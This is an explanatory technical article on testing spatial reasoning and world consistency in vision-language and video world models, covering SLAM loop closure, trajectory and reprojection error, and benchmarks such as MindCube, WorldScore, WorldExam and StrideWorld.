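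Drawing a map did help with one kind of question. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini which of several objects was closest to another, its accuracy rose from 46% to 56% if it drew a map first. With the true map it reached 66%, or 78% on a finer 20 × 20 grid. Errors in Gemini's own map therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 10 points, and the coarse grid lowered it further. Asking the model to "think step by step" without a map lowered its average score across the benchmark.

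People averaged 79% on a sample of the benchmark's questions, 33 points above the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the 33-point gap doesn't apply to current models.

### Better maps and better answers

A second benchmark, MindCube, tests whether models can combine a few photographs into one scene. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models 21,154 questions about three types of photo set. In "rotation" sets, the camera stays in one place and turns. In "around" sets, it moves around a group of objects that partly hide one another. In "among" sets, each photo shows the same central object in front of a different neighbour, so the model must use that object to work out where the neighbours are.

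GPT-5 scored 93% on "rotation", 42% on "around" and 34% on "among", where chance is 32%. It could combine views from a single position but mostly failed when the position changed. The courtyard test requires combining views from different positions, since each room is visible from a different place.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's drawn map matched the true layout in every pairwise relation between objects. They ran these experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 1,050 of the questions:

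| Training | What the model produces | Fully correct maps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer only | – | 37.8% |
| None | Map, reasoning, answer | 7.4% | 41.3% |
| Examples | Answer only | – | 52.7% |
| Examples | Reasoning, answer | – | 55.4% |
| Examples | Map, answer | 45.5% | 54.3% |
| Examples | Map, reasoning, answer | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Reasoning, answer | – | 59.1% |
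| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Map, reasoning, answer | 35.3% | 61.3% |

The paper attributes its main result, a rise from 37.8% to 61.3%, to drawing a map and then reasoning about it. But ordinary training on questions and answers accounts for about 15 of those 23.5 points. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, drawing a map added only 2.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance with 1,050 questions.

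Better maps didn't reliably produce better answers. The model that drew the most accurate maps gave fewer correct answers than one that drew worse maps and then reasoned. Giving the untrained model a correct map, with no reasoning, lowered its accuracy from 37.8% to 32.0%.

A model can also get a high map score through a shortcut. When the training maps always listed objects in the same spatial order, the model that drew a map before answering got 89.1% of its maps fully correct, up from 45.5%, but its answer accuracy hardly improved (54.3% to 54.4%). Wang and colleagues therefore used a random order for their main results.

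More recent systems give the model outside help. *CoCoSI* (2026) has several AI agents build a shared grid map and check one another's work, which improves answers without extra training. Later answers can draw on the same map, but errors in it will affect all of them.

*WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) connects a vision-language model to a world model. The vision-language model chooses a camera move, which the world model simulates, and it receives the world model's internal features instead of a picture. This raised average performance across MindCube, VSI-Bench and a third benchmark by 16.0% over the vision-language model alone. The answers depend on whether the simulated view fits the real room, so training withholds credit for a step when the simulation goes too far beyond what the camera has seen.

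Route planning remains especially difficult. In a preliminary comparison for *WorldMind*, models fine-tuned on ordinary images scored 65.2% on VSI-Bench questions about relative direction but 35.8% on route planning. Models fine-tuned on world-model features scored 67.2% and 38.1%. A route combines several directions, so models can be fairly good at single relations and still fail to combine them. These models were small, and the strongest current ones may do better.

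### Finding objects that have left the frame

Vision models may hold spatial information that never appears in a drawing or an answer. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, looked for it in ten models, including image encoders, video generators and a world model. They left the models unchanged and trained probes on features from videos of indoor scenes. One probe estimated the camera's pose (its position and orientation), and another estimated the direction to an object that had gone out of view. The table shows eight of the models.

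| Model | Type | Camera pose score (1 is perfect) | Average error for unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.39 | 33° |
| VideoMAE | Video encoder | 0.20 | 36° |
| V-JEPA2 | Video encoder | 0.19 | 45° |
| Aether | World model | 0.02 | 61° |
| Wan | Video generator | 0.07 | 62° |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 0.04 | 65° |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-language model | 0.03 | 69° |
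| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.03 | 71° |

Pointing in a random direction would give an average error of 90°. Across all ten models, the ranking for unseen objects correlated at 0.76 with the ranking for camera pose, but at no more than 0.43 with rankings for depth and other properties of the visible scene. This makes sense because pointing to a sofa from the next room requires tracking how the camera has moved since the sofa was in view. DINOv2 does very well on the visible scene but poorly on objects outside it.

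Fast3R may lead partly because its training data included some of the test scenes. The ranking also depends on which layer the researchers probe. V-JEPA2's error fell to 28.8° with a different layer and a short clip.

A model can score well without remembering where the object was. The probe also receives a description of the object, taken from the earlier frames. Yin and colleagues compared features from the whole clip with features from the current frame alone. Including the earlier frames reduced the error by about 10° for V-JEPA2 and Wan, but made no measurable difference for VideoMAE, one of the most accurate models. VideoMAE's probe may have inferred the direction from the visible part of the room, just as someone facing a television can guess that the sofa is behind them.

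The error was larger for longer clips in all eight models compared this way. For VideoMAE, it rose from 30° after 8 frames to 55° after 24. The increase may be drift over the extra frames, or it may arise because the longer clips ended at different camera positions.

Spatial information also became harder to read in a model's predictions. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to read depth from V-JEPA2's features for real frames, then applied it to features that V-JEPA2 had predicted two steps ahead. The average error rose from 0.182 to 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.241 from assuming a typical room layout. A new probe trained on the predictions reduced the error to 0.223. The predictions therefore kept some of the geometry, but in a changed form that the original probe couldn't read properly.

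The final experiments tested whether the features help with choosing actions. Given a picture of a goal and two possible camera moves, a probe chose the better move 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. A probe given only the moves was right 68% of the time, and giving the trained probe the wrong goal cut its accuracy by 12 to 21 percentage points. So the features contain some information useful for choosing between moves.

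Producing a move from scratch was much harder. The probe's move brought the camera closer to the goal in only 50% to 60% of cases. Swapping in a goal from another scene changed the move's direction by 30° to 46° on average, but the probe made progress no more reliably with the correct goal than with the wrong one. The probe was small and never controlled a moving camera, so a better controller might use the same features more successfully.

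## Loop closure and trajectory error, from robot mapping to generated video

Suppose a robot drives once round the courtyard house and stops beside the green sofa where it started. Its own record of the trip will probably misplace the stopping point, perhaps by half a metre. Roboticists have ways to detect, measure and repair this error. Researchers now apply the same tools to video world models, because a generated video implies a camera moving through a space, and software can estimate the camera's path from the frames.

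### How a robot closes a loop

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to map the building and work out its own position at the same time, because each task depends on the other. Roboticists call this simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

The robot begins with odometry, an estimate of how it has moved from one moment to the next. It might count the turns of its wheels or compare successive camera images. It adds up these movements to estimate its current pose. An error in one movement carries over into every later pose, so the estimated pose drifts.

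Loop closure limits the drift. When the robot recognises that it has returned to a known place, it adjusts the map to match. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) needed loop closure in *Sekai2* for 1,283 panoramic videos they had recorded to train video world models. The videos averaged 7.5 minutes, or about 13,000 frames. The camera operator returned to the start whenever possible, but two views of the same place could end up far apart in the first estimates of the camera's path.

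To detect loops, the researchers matched small visual features between frames from the beginning and end of each video. Such a match can be false, because different places can look alike, so they also checked the geometry. If a panoramic camera has returned to the same spot but faces another way, a single rotation should turn the old view into the new one. With rₖ as the direction to feature k in the old view and r′ₖ as its direction in the new one, they found the rotation R that minimises

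Σₖ ‖r′ₖ − Rrₖ‖²

and took the median angle that remained between the two sets of directions. If the camera is really somewhere else, nearby objects shift relative to distant ones. No rotation can undo that shift, so the remaining angle is large and the software rejects the match.

This check works well for two similar spots a few metres apart. It probably wouldn't distinguish two identical rooms, because a camera at matching points in both would record the same directions. Rats took many sessions to tell such rooms apart, and a robot also has to rely on its record of the route.

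Once the software has accepted a match, it builds a pose graph. Each node is a pose, and each link is a measured relation between two poses. Odometry links each pose to the next, while a loop closure links two poses from different times. The software then moves all the poses to minimise

F = Σ eᵢⱼᵀ Ωᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the difference between the measured relation of poses i and j and their current relation on the map, and Ωᵢⱼ sets how much that measurement counts. Leaving the whole mismatch at the end of the loop would make one term very large. Small changes all the way round cost less in total, so the correction spreads along the path.

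He and colleagues gave the odometry's rotations much more weight than its distances. Their loop closures required only the two camera positions to coincide, since the operator could return facing another way. They corrected 1,051 of the 1,283 paths and left the rest unchanged because they found no reliable match. That was sensible because a false match can distort correct parts of the map, while a missed loop only leaves the existing drift in place.

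### A square walk with 91° turns

A robot sets out to walk a square with 10 m sides, but it turns 91° instead of 90° at each corner.

| Point | Intended position (m) | Actual position (m) | Distance apart (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First corner | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
| Second corner | (10, 10) | (9.83, 10.00) | 0.17 |
| Third corner | (0, 10) | (−0.17, 9.65) | 0.39 |
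| End | (0, 0) | (0.35, −0.34) | 0.49 |

Each turn is off by only 1°, yet the path misses its start by about 0.49 m.

The numbers are the same if the robot walks a perfect square and its odometry records each turn as 91°. In that case, loop closure can repair the record. After the fourth turn, the recorded heading is 4° away from the starting heading. If the robot recognises the starting view, a pose graph can take 1° off each turn, which restores the square exactly only because the four errors are equal. If one turn had caused the whole 4° error, the graph would still take 1° off each turn, and the repaired loop would have the wrong shape.

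Three measures describe the error in a path. Let pᵢ be the true positions and qᵢ the estimated ones, for points 1 to n. For a path that should end where it began, the loop gap is

gap = ‖qₙ − q₁‖

which is 0.49 m here. It needs no record of the true path except the fact that it closed.

Absolute trajectory error (ATE) compares the whole path with the true one, after the rotation R and shift t that make them fit best:

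ATE = min over R, t of √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − (Rqᵢ + t)‖² )

Without the alignment, the five points in the table give an error of 0.29 m. Rotating the path by about 1.5° and shifting it slightly reduces this to 0.18 m.

Relative pose error (RPE) compares movements over a chosen interval of k steps instead of positions. With Pᵢ and Qᵢ as the true and estimated poses, written as matrices that combine position and orientation, the error in one movement is

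Eᵢ = (Pᵢ⁻¹Pᵢ₊ₖ)⁻¹(Qᵢ⁻¹Qᵢ₊ₖ)

RPE is the root mean square of the distances in all the Eᵢ, and a similar calculation gives the rotation error. If each step consists of one side and the turn after it, the square walk has a relative error of 0 m and 1° over one step, and 0.17 m and 2° over two.

The choice of interval matters because relative error over one step doesn't show how drift accumulates. If the robot keeps walking with the same fault, it is 4.8 m from its start after ten laps, but the one-step relative error is still 0 m and 1°. If it instead alternates between turns of 91° and 89°, every turn is still wrong by 1° and the one-step relative error is unchanged, but the path closes exactly. The path is a slightly slanted square, so a loop gap of zero doesn't prove that the robot followed the right path.

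### Absolute or relative error

Kümmerle, Steder and colleagues (2009) argued in *On Measuring the Accuracy of SLAM Algorithms* that measuring error in a single global reference frame has serious shortcomings. They proposed a measure that uses only relative relations between poses. In *A Comparison of SLAM Algorithms Based on a Graph of Relations*, Burgard, Stachniss and colleagues (2009) described this measure as the energy needed to deform the estimated path into the true one, as if springs connected the poses.

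The same mistake can produce different absolute errors depending on where it occurs along the path. Suppose a robot drives straight for 100 m and its odometry makes a single heading error of 1°. If that happens halfway, the absolute error after alignment is about 0.13 m. If it happens in the first metre, nearly the whole estimated path is a straight line pointing the wrong way, so the alignment rotates it back and almost no error remains. A relative error over short intervals is the same in both cases.

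*A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems*, by Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues (2012), provides tools for measuring both relative and absolute error. The benchmark has 39 recordings from a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, with true poses from a motion-capture system. Sturm and colleagues suggest relative error for measuring odometry drift, or accuracy at loop closures when only a few true relations between poses are available. They consider absolute error well suited to visual SLAM when the true position is known throughout. TUM's *Submission form for automatic evaluation of RGB-D SLAM results*, the benchmark's online tool, also recommends absolute error for visual SLAM.

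The two measures are related. *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* (2019) treats the true path as uncertain and generalises both errors into likelihoods, which allows it to derive theoretical connections between them. For a test of global consistency, which poses are compared seems to matter more than which measure is used. A relative error between the first and last poses of a loop includes the loop gap, while one between neighbouring frames mostly describes smoothness.

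Sturm and colleagues' two longest tours, for example, left the motion-capture area, so the true poses are known only near the beginning and end. Those poses are enough to check whether the estimated end is in the right place relative to the start, but not to calculate absolute error along the whole path.

Both measures assess the path, though a user may care more about the map. Sturm and colleagues note that testers can lay a map over a floor plan and look for faults such as double walls, which appear when the robot records one wall in two positions. *Overlap Displacement Error* proposes a metric for this kind of fault. It measures how far pose errors separate sensor readings that should overlap.

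### Recovering a camera path from generated video

When a robot's map of a real building is inconsistent, the error is in the estimate, because the building is consistent. A generated video isn't footage of a real building, so if its camera path fails to close, the model may not have followed the command, it may have changed the layout, or the software may have estimated the path incorrectly.

The tester gives the model a starting image and a camera path, or actions or text that describe one. An estimator then recovers the camera's pose in every frame of the resulting video, along with the depth of the visible surfaces. The tester places the recovered and commanded paths at the same starting pose and rescales one to fit the other. The remaining difference between them is the trajectory error. Rescaling is necessary because ordinary video doesn't determine the size of a scene. A camera moving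 1 m through a small room can record the same images as one moving 2 m through a room twice as large.

The depths allow a further check, called reprojection error. Take the pixel at the corner of the green sofa. Its depth and the camera's pose place that corner at a point in three-dimensional space. Projecting the point into another frame predicts where the corner should appear there, and the error is the distance from that prediction to where it does appear:

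reprojection error = (1/|V|) Σ ‖p* − Π(P)‖

Here V is the set of points visible in both frames, P is the three-dimensional point, Π(P) is its predicted position in the image, and p* is its observed position.

### WorldScore

*WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used both checks on 19 models. Of the benchmark's 3,000 test cases, 2,000 show static scenes with camera movements such as pulling back or moving right. The estimator is DROID-SLAM, which calculates a depth for every pixel and repeatedly adjusts the depths and camera poses to fit the motion between frames.

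For each frame, the camera error combines the rotation error in degrees, e_θ, with the distance error after rescaling, e_t:

e_camera = √(e_θ · e_t)

Multiplying the two gives a frame with no rotation error a perfect result, no matter how far the camera has strayed.

The researchers converted all errors to scores out of 100, where higher is better. The six models that build explicit 3D scenes scored 85 to 94 for camera control. The best of the 12 video models, a text-to-video version of CogVideoX, scored 40. Many of the video models could follow a camera path only as a written description, so some of the gap comes from how testers can control them.

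The gap was smaller for 3D consistency, which is based on reprojection error. The 3D models scored 77 to 90, and the video models scored 39 to 86. The version of CogVideoX that starts from an image scored highest among the video models, though it scored only 38 for camera control. Duan and colleagues observed that image-to-video models tend to stay near the viewpoint of the starting image. That probably raised the consistency score, since a model generates little new geometry when the camera hardly moves.

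### WorldExam

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldExam*, tested 20 newer models with an estimator called VGGT-Ω. Six models take a camera path as input, seven take actions such as "move left", and seven take text. For models that take a camera path, the distance error is

e_t = min over s ≥ 0 of (1/T) Σₜ ‖s·cₜ − c*ₜ‖

where cₜ is the recovered camera position in frame t, c*ₜ is the commanded position and s is a single scale for the whole video. The camera control score falls to zero when this error reaches 0.5 or the average rotation error reaches 15°.

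In another task, the camera moves away from its starting view and back again. Yang and colleagues count a return as successful if the camera's recovered position is within 10% of the greatest outward distance from its starting point. For a turn, the recovered direction must be within 5° of the original. They also compare the image at the return with the starting image.

| Model | Input | 3D consistency | Camera control | Successful returns |
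|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVerse | Camera path | 98.2 | 97.3 | 100% |
| Voyager | Camera path | 89.5 | 56.2 | 99.5% |
| WorldPlay | Actions | 98.7 | 92.7 | 79% |
| Infinite-World | Actions | 99.9 | 71.7 | 64.5% |
| Yume 1.5 | Actions | 98.4 | 75.7 | 25.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | Text | 99.4 | 63.3 | 50.5% |
| Kling 2.5 | Text | 99.9 | 50.2 | 32.5% |

Kling 2.5 has nearly the highest 3D consistency score of all 20 models, but its camera returned in only a third of cases. Voyager's camera almost always returned, even though Voyager has the lowest consistency score. A 3D consistency score close to 100 therefore doesn't show that the camera can return. A failed return may only mean that the model didn't follow the text, so these results don't show that Kling 2.5 generates a less consistent world than Voyager.

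Moving less also raises these scores. When Yang and colleagues varied how far they commanded NeoVerse to travel, its 3D consistency score was 99.9 at a tenth of the normal distance and 96.3 at twice the normal distance. They therefore adjusted the commands for all six models that take a camera path, so that a sideways move shifted a chosen object by half the width of the image. They did not adjust the commands for the other 14 models, so small movements may still raise those models' scores.

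### Points that never share a frame

Reprojection error covers only points that appear in both frames of a pair. WorldScore pairs consecutive frames, and WorldExam pairs frames that are close together. In the fresh-room version of the courtyard house, the sofa and the dining table that replaces it never appear in the same frame, so the contradiction between them does not add to the error.

The reprojection error formula works for any two views of the same place. *MultiWorld* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare what several players or robots see at the same moment. The paper abbreviates it to "RPE", which usually stands for relative pose error, so readers need to check which one a paper reports. A tester could compare the first and last views of a loop in the same way, but the software has to find matching points first. If the sofa has gone, the software may find no matches there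 to measure, and the average error over the points that do match could still be low.

### Errors that restarting and rescaling remove

Scoring a long video in short chunks can hide drift. In *Momentum*, Savov, Ailuro and colleagues (2026) present a video world model for street scenes and score it with a protocol from an earlier system, Seoul World Model. They divide each video into chunks of 32 frames, or about three seconds at 10 frames a second. For each chunk, they reset the starting pose to zero and divide all distances by the largest distance in that chunk.

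In the town that Momentum had not trained on, its average rotation error was 0.018 radians, or about 1°. Over a 300-frame recording, the camera would finish 9° away from the correct heading if each of nine chunks ended 1° off in the same direction, but it would finish facing the right way if the errors cancelled. The score would be the same in both cases, as it was for the two versions of the square walk.

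Rescaling each chunk also hides changes in scale between chunks. If a model makes the second half of a hallway half as long as it should be, and the change falls between two chunks, the translation error is unaffected because each chunk gets its own scale. Savov and colleagues also compare the generated frames with the true ones, which would detect a good deal of long-range drift that the trajectory error alone would miss.

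WorldExam uses a single scale per video for models that take a camera path, so it would detect a hallway that changes length halfway through the video. It can't detect that a whole world is the wrong size, because a square path with 5 m sides would match a commanded square with 10 m sides. The formula also permits a scale of zero. If the command is to turn on the spot but the camera also slides across the room, this scale reduces the slide to nothing, and the distance error is zero.

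The scoring is more lenient for models that take actions or text. A command such as "turn right" doesn't specify an angle, so Yang and colleagues compare each turn with a steady turn of the same size. They also fit a separate scale to each straight movement. This is fair to the models, but a turn of 91° counts as correct, and so does a trip of 10 m out and 5 m back. This may partly explain why Yume 1.5 scored 75.7 for camera control but rarely returned to its starting point.

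Limiting video length removes drift even more directly. Yang and colleagues restricted models that can generate video indefinitely to between 100 and 200 frames, so that declining quality in very long videos wouldn't bias the results. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but drift over long videos is one of the main things a test of global consistency needs to measure.

### The estimator as judge

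All of these scores assume that the estimator is right. The estimator uses methods developed for real video, which assume that the scene is a single rigid space, and a generated video may break that assumption.

An estimator can hide a contradiction. If a hallway stretches while the camera moves along it, the frames may look like those from a slower camera in an ordinary hallway, and the estimator will reconstruct the ordinary hallway. WorldScore calculates reprojection error after DROID-SLAM has adjusted the poses and depths to agree as well as possible, so it measures only the remaining disagreement. Sturm and colleagues had already warned against relying on errors of this type, because a system that ignores its sensor data altogether gets an error of zero.

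Loop closure can make the smoothing worse. If a generated walk makes four 91° turns and then shows the original view of the sofa, an estimator with loop closure may take 1° off each turn and output a perfect square. This correction, useful in robot mapping, would hide the error the tester wanted to find.

A low pixel error is also only weak evidence that the poses are correct. He et al. checked their estimated paths against matching features in frames half a second apart. The median error was 0.12 pixels for the older part of their data and 0.43 for the newer part. When they deliberately used poses from the wrong part of each video, the median error rose to 2.83 pixels, but 74% of the clips still had errors below 5 pixels.

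Estimators also disagree about real video. He and colleagues compared their paths with a separate reconstruction by DROID-SLAM for 1,000 clips. The median absolute trajectory error between the two was 1.76% of the path's length. On the 40 m square walk, that would be about 0.7 m, compared with the 0.49 m gap and the aligned error of 0.18 m. The comparison with a short walk is rough, but a small loop gap in a generated video could easily come from the estimator. Agreement between the two wouldn't prove accuracy because, as He and colleagues point out, the software behind their paths also uses DROID-SLAM.

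Yang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the estimator by scoring the same videos again with another one, Depth Anything 3. NeoVerse, WorldPlay and Hailuo 2.3 remained the best models in their groups, and the overall scores changed by an average of only 3.09%. However, camera control makes up just a quarter of the overall score, and half of the score measures visual quality and short-range stability. Some of the camera results changed much more:

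| Model | Distance error, VGGT-Ω | Distance error, Depth Anything 3 | Camera control, VGGT-Ω | Camera control, Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVerse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| WorldPlay | 0.04 | 0.08 | 92.7 | 88.3 |
| Astra | 0.31 | 0.71 | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 49.2 | 28.5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 40.8 | 21.3 |

The distance error rose for all 14 models that take actions or text, and changed by no more than 0.01 for the six that take a camera path. Rotation errors hardly changed for any model. The likely cause is that when an action or text command calls for a turn on the spot, Yang and colleagues measure how far the camera slides without rescaling the distance. The two estimators may use different units. If so, the change is weak evidence about which estimator tracks the camera better, but the scores of those 14 models depend partly on an arbitrary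 choice of scale.

Savov and colleagues reduce this kind of problem by running the same estimator on the generated video and the true video of the same route, then comparing the two estimated paths. This cancels any bias that affects both videos equally, but not estimator failures that occur only on impossible scenes, since those scenes can appear only in the generated video.

A more direct check would be to run the estimator on rendered scenes with known faults, such as the hidden jumps in the wormhole maze. A tester could render one walk through an ordinary building and another through a building with a jump of known size, then see whether the estimated paths differ by that amount. If they don't, the estimator can't be trusted to find the same fault in a generated world.

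## Tests that actions undo and combine correctly

Testers know what some sequences of camera commands should do without measuring the scene. A step forward and a step back should cancel, and four equal moves forward, each followed by a right-angled turn in the same direction, should bring the camera back to its start. Testers can use such sequences to check a video world model in any scene, even an invented one.

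### Three conditions

*World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as three equations. Let f(s, a) be the next state the model predicts for action a in state s.

- *Identity:* f(s, e) = s. Doing nothing (e) changes nothing.
- *Inverse:* f(f(s, a), a⁻¹) = s. An action followed by its reverse (a⁻¹) leads back to the starting state.
- *Compatibility:* f(f(s, a₁), a₂) = f(s, a₁ ∘ a₂). Two actions in a row have the same result as the single action they amount to (a₁ ∘ a₂).

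The third condition requires any two action sequences with the same net motion to end in the same state. Together with the first condition, it implies the second, because an action followed by its reverse is equivalent to doing nothing. Wang and colleagues still test reversal separately because reversal failures are easy to see.

Mathematicians call a set of actions with these properties a group. Moves and turns on a flat floor form the group SE(2). A model that met the conditions exactly would pass the courtyard test, because the four walks and turns amount to doing nothing. It would also bring back the green sofa, because s stands for the whole state. The published scores, however, compare only the camera's position and direction.

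### From equations to scores

The test starts from recordings of real robots. Each action is a small increment (Δx, Δy, Δθ), which gives the movement along two axes and the change in heading.

1. *Build the probes.* For identity, the researchers insert pauses, in which every increment is zero. For inverse, they follow a stretch of actions with the same actions negated and in reverse order. For compatibility, they add up the increments in a short window and share out the total differently. Step i of the new sequence is bᵢ = wᵢ Σⱼ aⱼ, where the weights wᵢ are random and add up to 1.
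2. *Generate the rollouts.* The model produces a video for each sequence.
3. *Recover the poses.* DROID-SLAM estimates the camera's path from the frames.
4. *Measure the mismatch.* The distance between two poses combines position p and rotation R:

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ + α d_R(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where α sets how much rotation counts. For the first two conditions, the researchers compare the poses before and after the pause or the round trip. For the third, they compare the ends of the two rollouts. The average of the three errors is the group-action consistency error.

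A video model involves chance, so it can produce different videos from identical commands. To measure this separately, the researchers generate N = 5 rollouts from the same image and actions, then average the distance over all pairs of rollouts and all T frames:

spread = 2/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (1/T) Σₜ d(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, sₜ⁽ʲ⁾)

### Errors in the Navigation World Model

The main model tested is the Navigation World Model, from *Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It has about a billion parameters and predicts what a moving robot will see. The table compares its errors on RECON, a set of outdoor robot recordings, with those of another model, DIAMOND.

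| Model | Doing nothing | Move and reverse | Same total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 2.47 | 2.38 | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| DIAMOND, trained on the conditions | 2.25 | 2.16 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| Navigation World Model | 2.10 | 2.29 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Navigation World Model, trained on the conditions | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

The paper gives no unit for these errors, and they mix distance with rotation, so 2.10 doesn't mean 2.10 metres. The error after a pause, when the camera should stay still, was almost as large as the error after a round trip, when it should return to its start. Sample frames show the view shifting during pauses, so at least some of this drift comes from the model. DROID-SLAM may add more, since a still camera gives it little information about depth. Scoring real footage from a stationary camera would show how much it adds, but the paper doesn't include such a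 score.

The reversal errors may be partly due to unfamiliar commands. Bar and colleagues removed backward movements from the robot recordings, so the model probably had few examples of reversing to learn from.

Random variation between rollouts could explain much of the compatibility error. The spread between rollouts with identical actions was 0.65 over 16 frames, not far below the 0.79 between rollouts with different actions that add up to the same total. The comparison is rough because the compatibility windows are only two, four or six steps long. Repeating identical actions over those windows would show how much of the error comes from the change in actions.

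### Training on the conditions

Wang and colleagues then trained both models further, with a penalty for breaking the conditions. They applied the penalty to the compressed codes that the models turn into frames, because recovering poses at every training step would have taken too much memory. The penalty is the squared difference between two codes that should match, such as those before and after a pause. Each training batch used one of the three conditions, over at most four steps (or four out and four back).

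The Navigation World Model's average error fell by 13%, from 1.73 to 1.50. Compatibility improved most (24%) and identity least (7%). The spread over 64 frames fell from 1.52 to 1.28. Continuing the training without the penalty reduced the spread only to 1.47, so the penalty accounts for most of the reduction. The average error also fell by about 15% on each of two other sets of robot recordings.

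These improvements are modest. The spread over 16 frames fell by 25%, and the compatibility error fell by about as much, so the model may have become less random without getting much better at combining actions.

The penalty compares codes for the whole picture, so during a pause it could also discourage any change in the scene, even one that a correct model should show, such as a pedestrian walking past.

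### Why steps and turns don't simply add up

The compatibility test treats two sequences as equivalent if their increments have the same total, but the order of steps and turns affects the final position. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), facing along the x-axis. If it drives 1 m forward and then turns 90° left, it ends at (1, 0). If it turns steadily while driving along a 1 m arc, it ends at about (0.64, 0.64). Both routes total 1 m forward and 90° left, but the endpoints are 0.73 m apart.

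The test redistributes the actions so that every new step contains the same mix of movement and turning. A straight drive followed by a turn becomes something close to an arc, which ends in a different position, so even a perfect simulator would get an error above zero.

Short windows limit the problem because they contain less movement and less turning. For a distance D and a small turn θ in radians, the gap is about Dθ/2. Halving the window halves both, which cuts the gap to about a quarter:

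| Movement and turn in the window | Gap between the ends | Gap as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m and 90° | 0.73 m | 73% |
| 0.5 m and 45° | 0.19 m | 39% |
| 0.25 m and 22.5° | 0.05 m | 20% |

As a share of the distance driven, though, the gap only halves each time.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that order matters in SE(2). It calls the sum a local approximation for short windows with small rotations, and says that longer routes with the same total needn't end in the same place. That is a fair defence of the test as a rough check, but the paper doesn't say how much the robots turned within the windows, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.79 a perfect model would also get. The training penalty has the same flaw, since it trains the model to match endpoints that should differ slightly.

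The reversal test makes a similar approximation by negating the numbers in an action instead of using the exact inverse given in the appendix. Suppose a single action moves the robot 1 m forward and then turns it 10° left. The negated action moves it 1 m back along its new heading and then turns it 10° right, so it ends 0.17 m from its start.

### Passing by standing still

A model that repeats its first frame regardless of the commands meets all three conditions perfectly and has zero spread. Any test of this kind therefore needs separate evidence that the camera moves as commanded.

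To avoid rewarding models for moving less, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Stable World Models*, score round trips by dividing the difference between the first and last images by how much the view changed along the way. Wang and colleagues instead compared generated frames with real ones. After the extra training, the Navigation World Model's frames were slightly closer to the real ones (0.364 instead of 0.386 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference), so it probably didn't improve just by moving less.

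Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show why this check matters in *WorldCycle*. They trained a model called WorldPlay with rewards for returning to its starting view, following actions and image quality. In 381-frame rollouts, training reduced the mismatch between the starting and final views by 46%, but raised action accuracy only from 0.073 to 0.095, where 1 is perfect. The same trained model had an action accuracy of 0.878 at 253 frames. The sharp drop between the two lengths may be partly due to a fault in the scoring, but the longer rollouts still provide little evidence that the model returned by following its commands.

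The tests also include routes that return to the start without retracing the path, such as a rectangle. These are harder to fake because a model can't pass them just by replaying its earlier frames in reverse, as it can in a there-and-back test.

Combined movements were much harder than single ones. When the commands moved and turned the camera at the same time, the original WorldPlay's action accuracy was 0.136, compared with 0.635 for basic commands over the same number of frames. Training raised the accuracy on combined commands to 0.553.

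### Exact predictions for longer routes

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *StrideWorld*, avoid adding up increments. They first have a model repeat one command, such as "forward", and measure the average camera motion per command over the first four steps. They call this motion the command's stride. For a route with commands a₁ to aₙ, they then predict the final pose by multiplying the strides in order:

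Ĥ = U₁U₂…Uₙ

Each U is a matrix that combines a movement with a turn. Matrix multiplication depends on order, so the prediction for "forward, then turn" correctly differs from the prediction for "turn, then forward".

The strides come from separate videos, so the pace test doesn't have to rescale the route to fit the prediction. In rendered videos where the camera's pace gradually increased by 50%, the test caught 94% of cases. A trajectory error with a fitted scale caught 43% at the same false-alarm rate.

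The benchmark also shows a problem with reversal tests. In most of the 15 models, "forward" and "back" consistently moved the camera by different amounts, so they didn't cancel. But a world in which "back" is a slightly shorter step can still be consistent, as long as the step stays the same length.

Most models did badly even when the predicted endpoint was based on their own stride length. On routes of 8 to 14 steps, only two models finished within one stride of that endpoint more than half the time. A stall is a step in which the camera hardly responds.

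| Model | Routes ending within one stride | Routes with a stall | Scene error relative to a rigid scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 2.0 | 84.3% | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 75.9% | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 42.5% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| SolarWM | 25.4% | 2.1% | 1.6 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 3.8% | 54.0% | 7.3 |
| H3-World | 0.2% | 36.1% | 1.6 |

Chance doesn't explain the misses. When the researchers regenerated the routes with different random seeds, the typical error was 1.8 to 3.7 times the spread between runs, depending on the model. Some models carried part of the previous command into the next one. A camera with momentum would do the same in a consistent world, so this carryover alone doesn't prove that the world is inconsistent.

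Training a version of HY-World 1.5 on rendered clips with exact camera paths reduced the share of routes with a stall from 72.0% to 11.2%. The clips came from a set of only 112.

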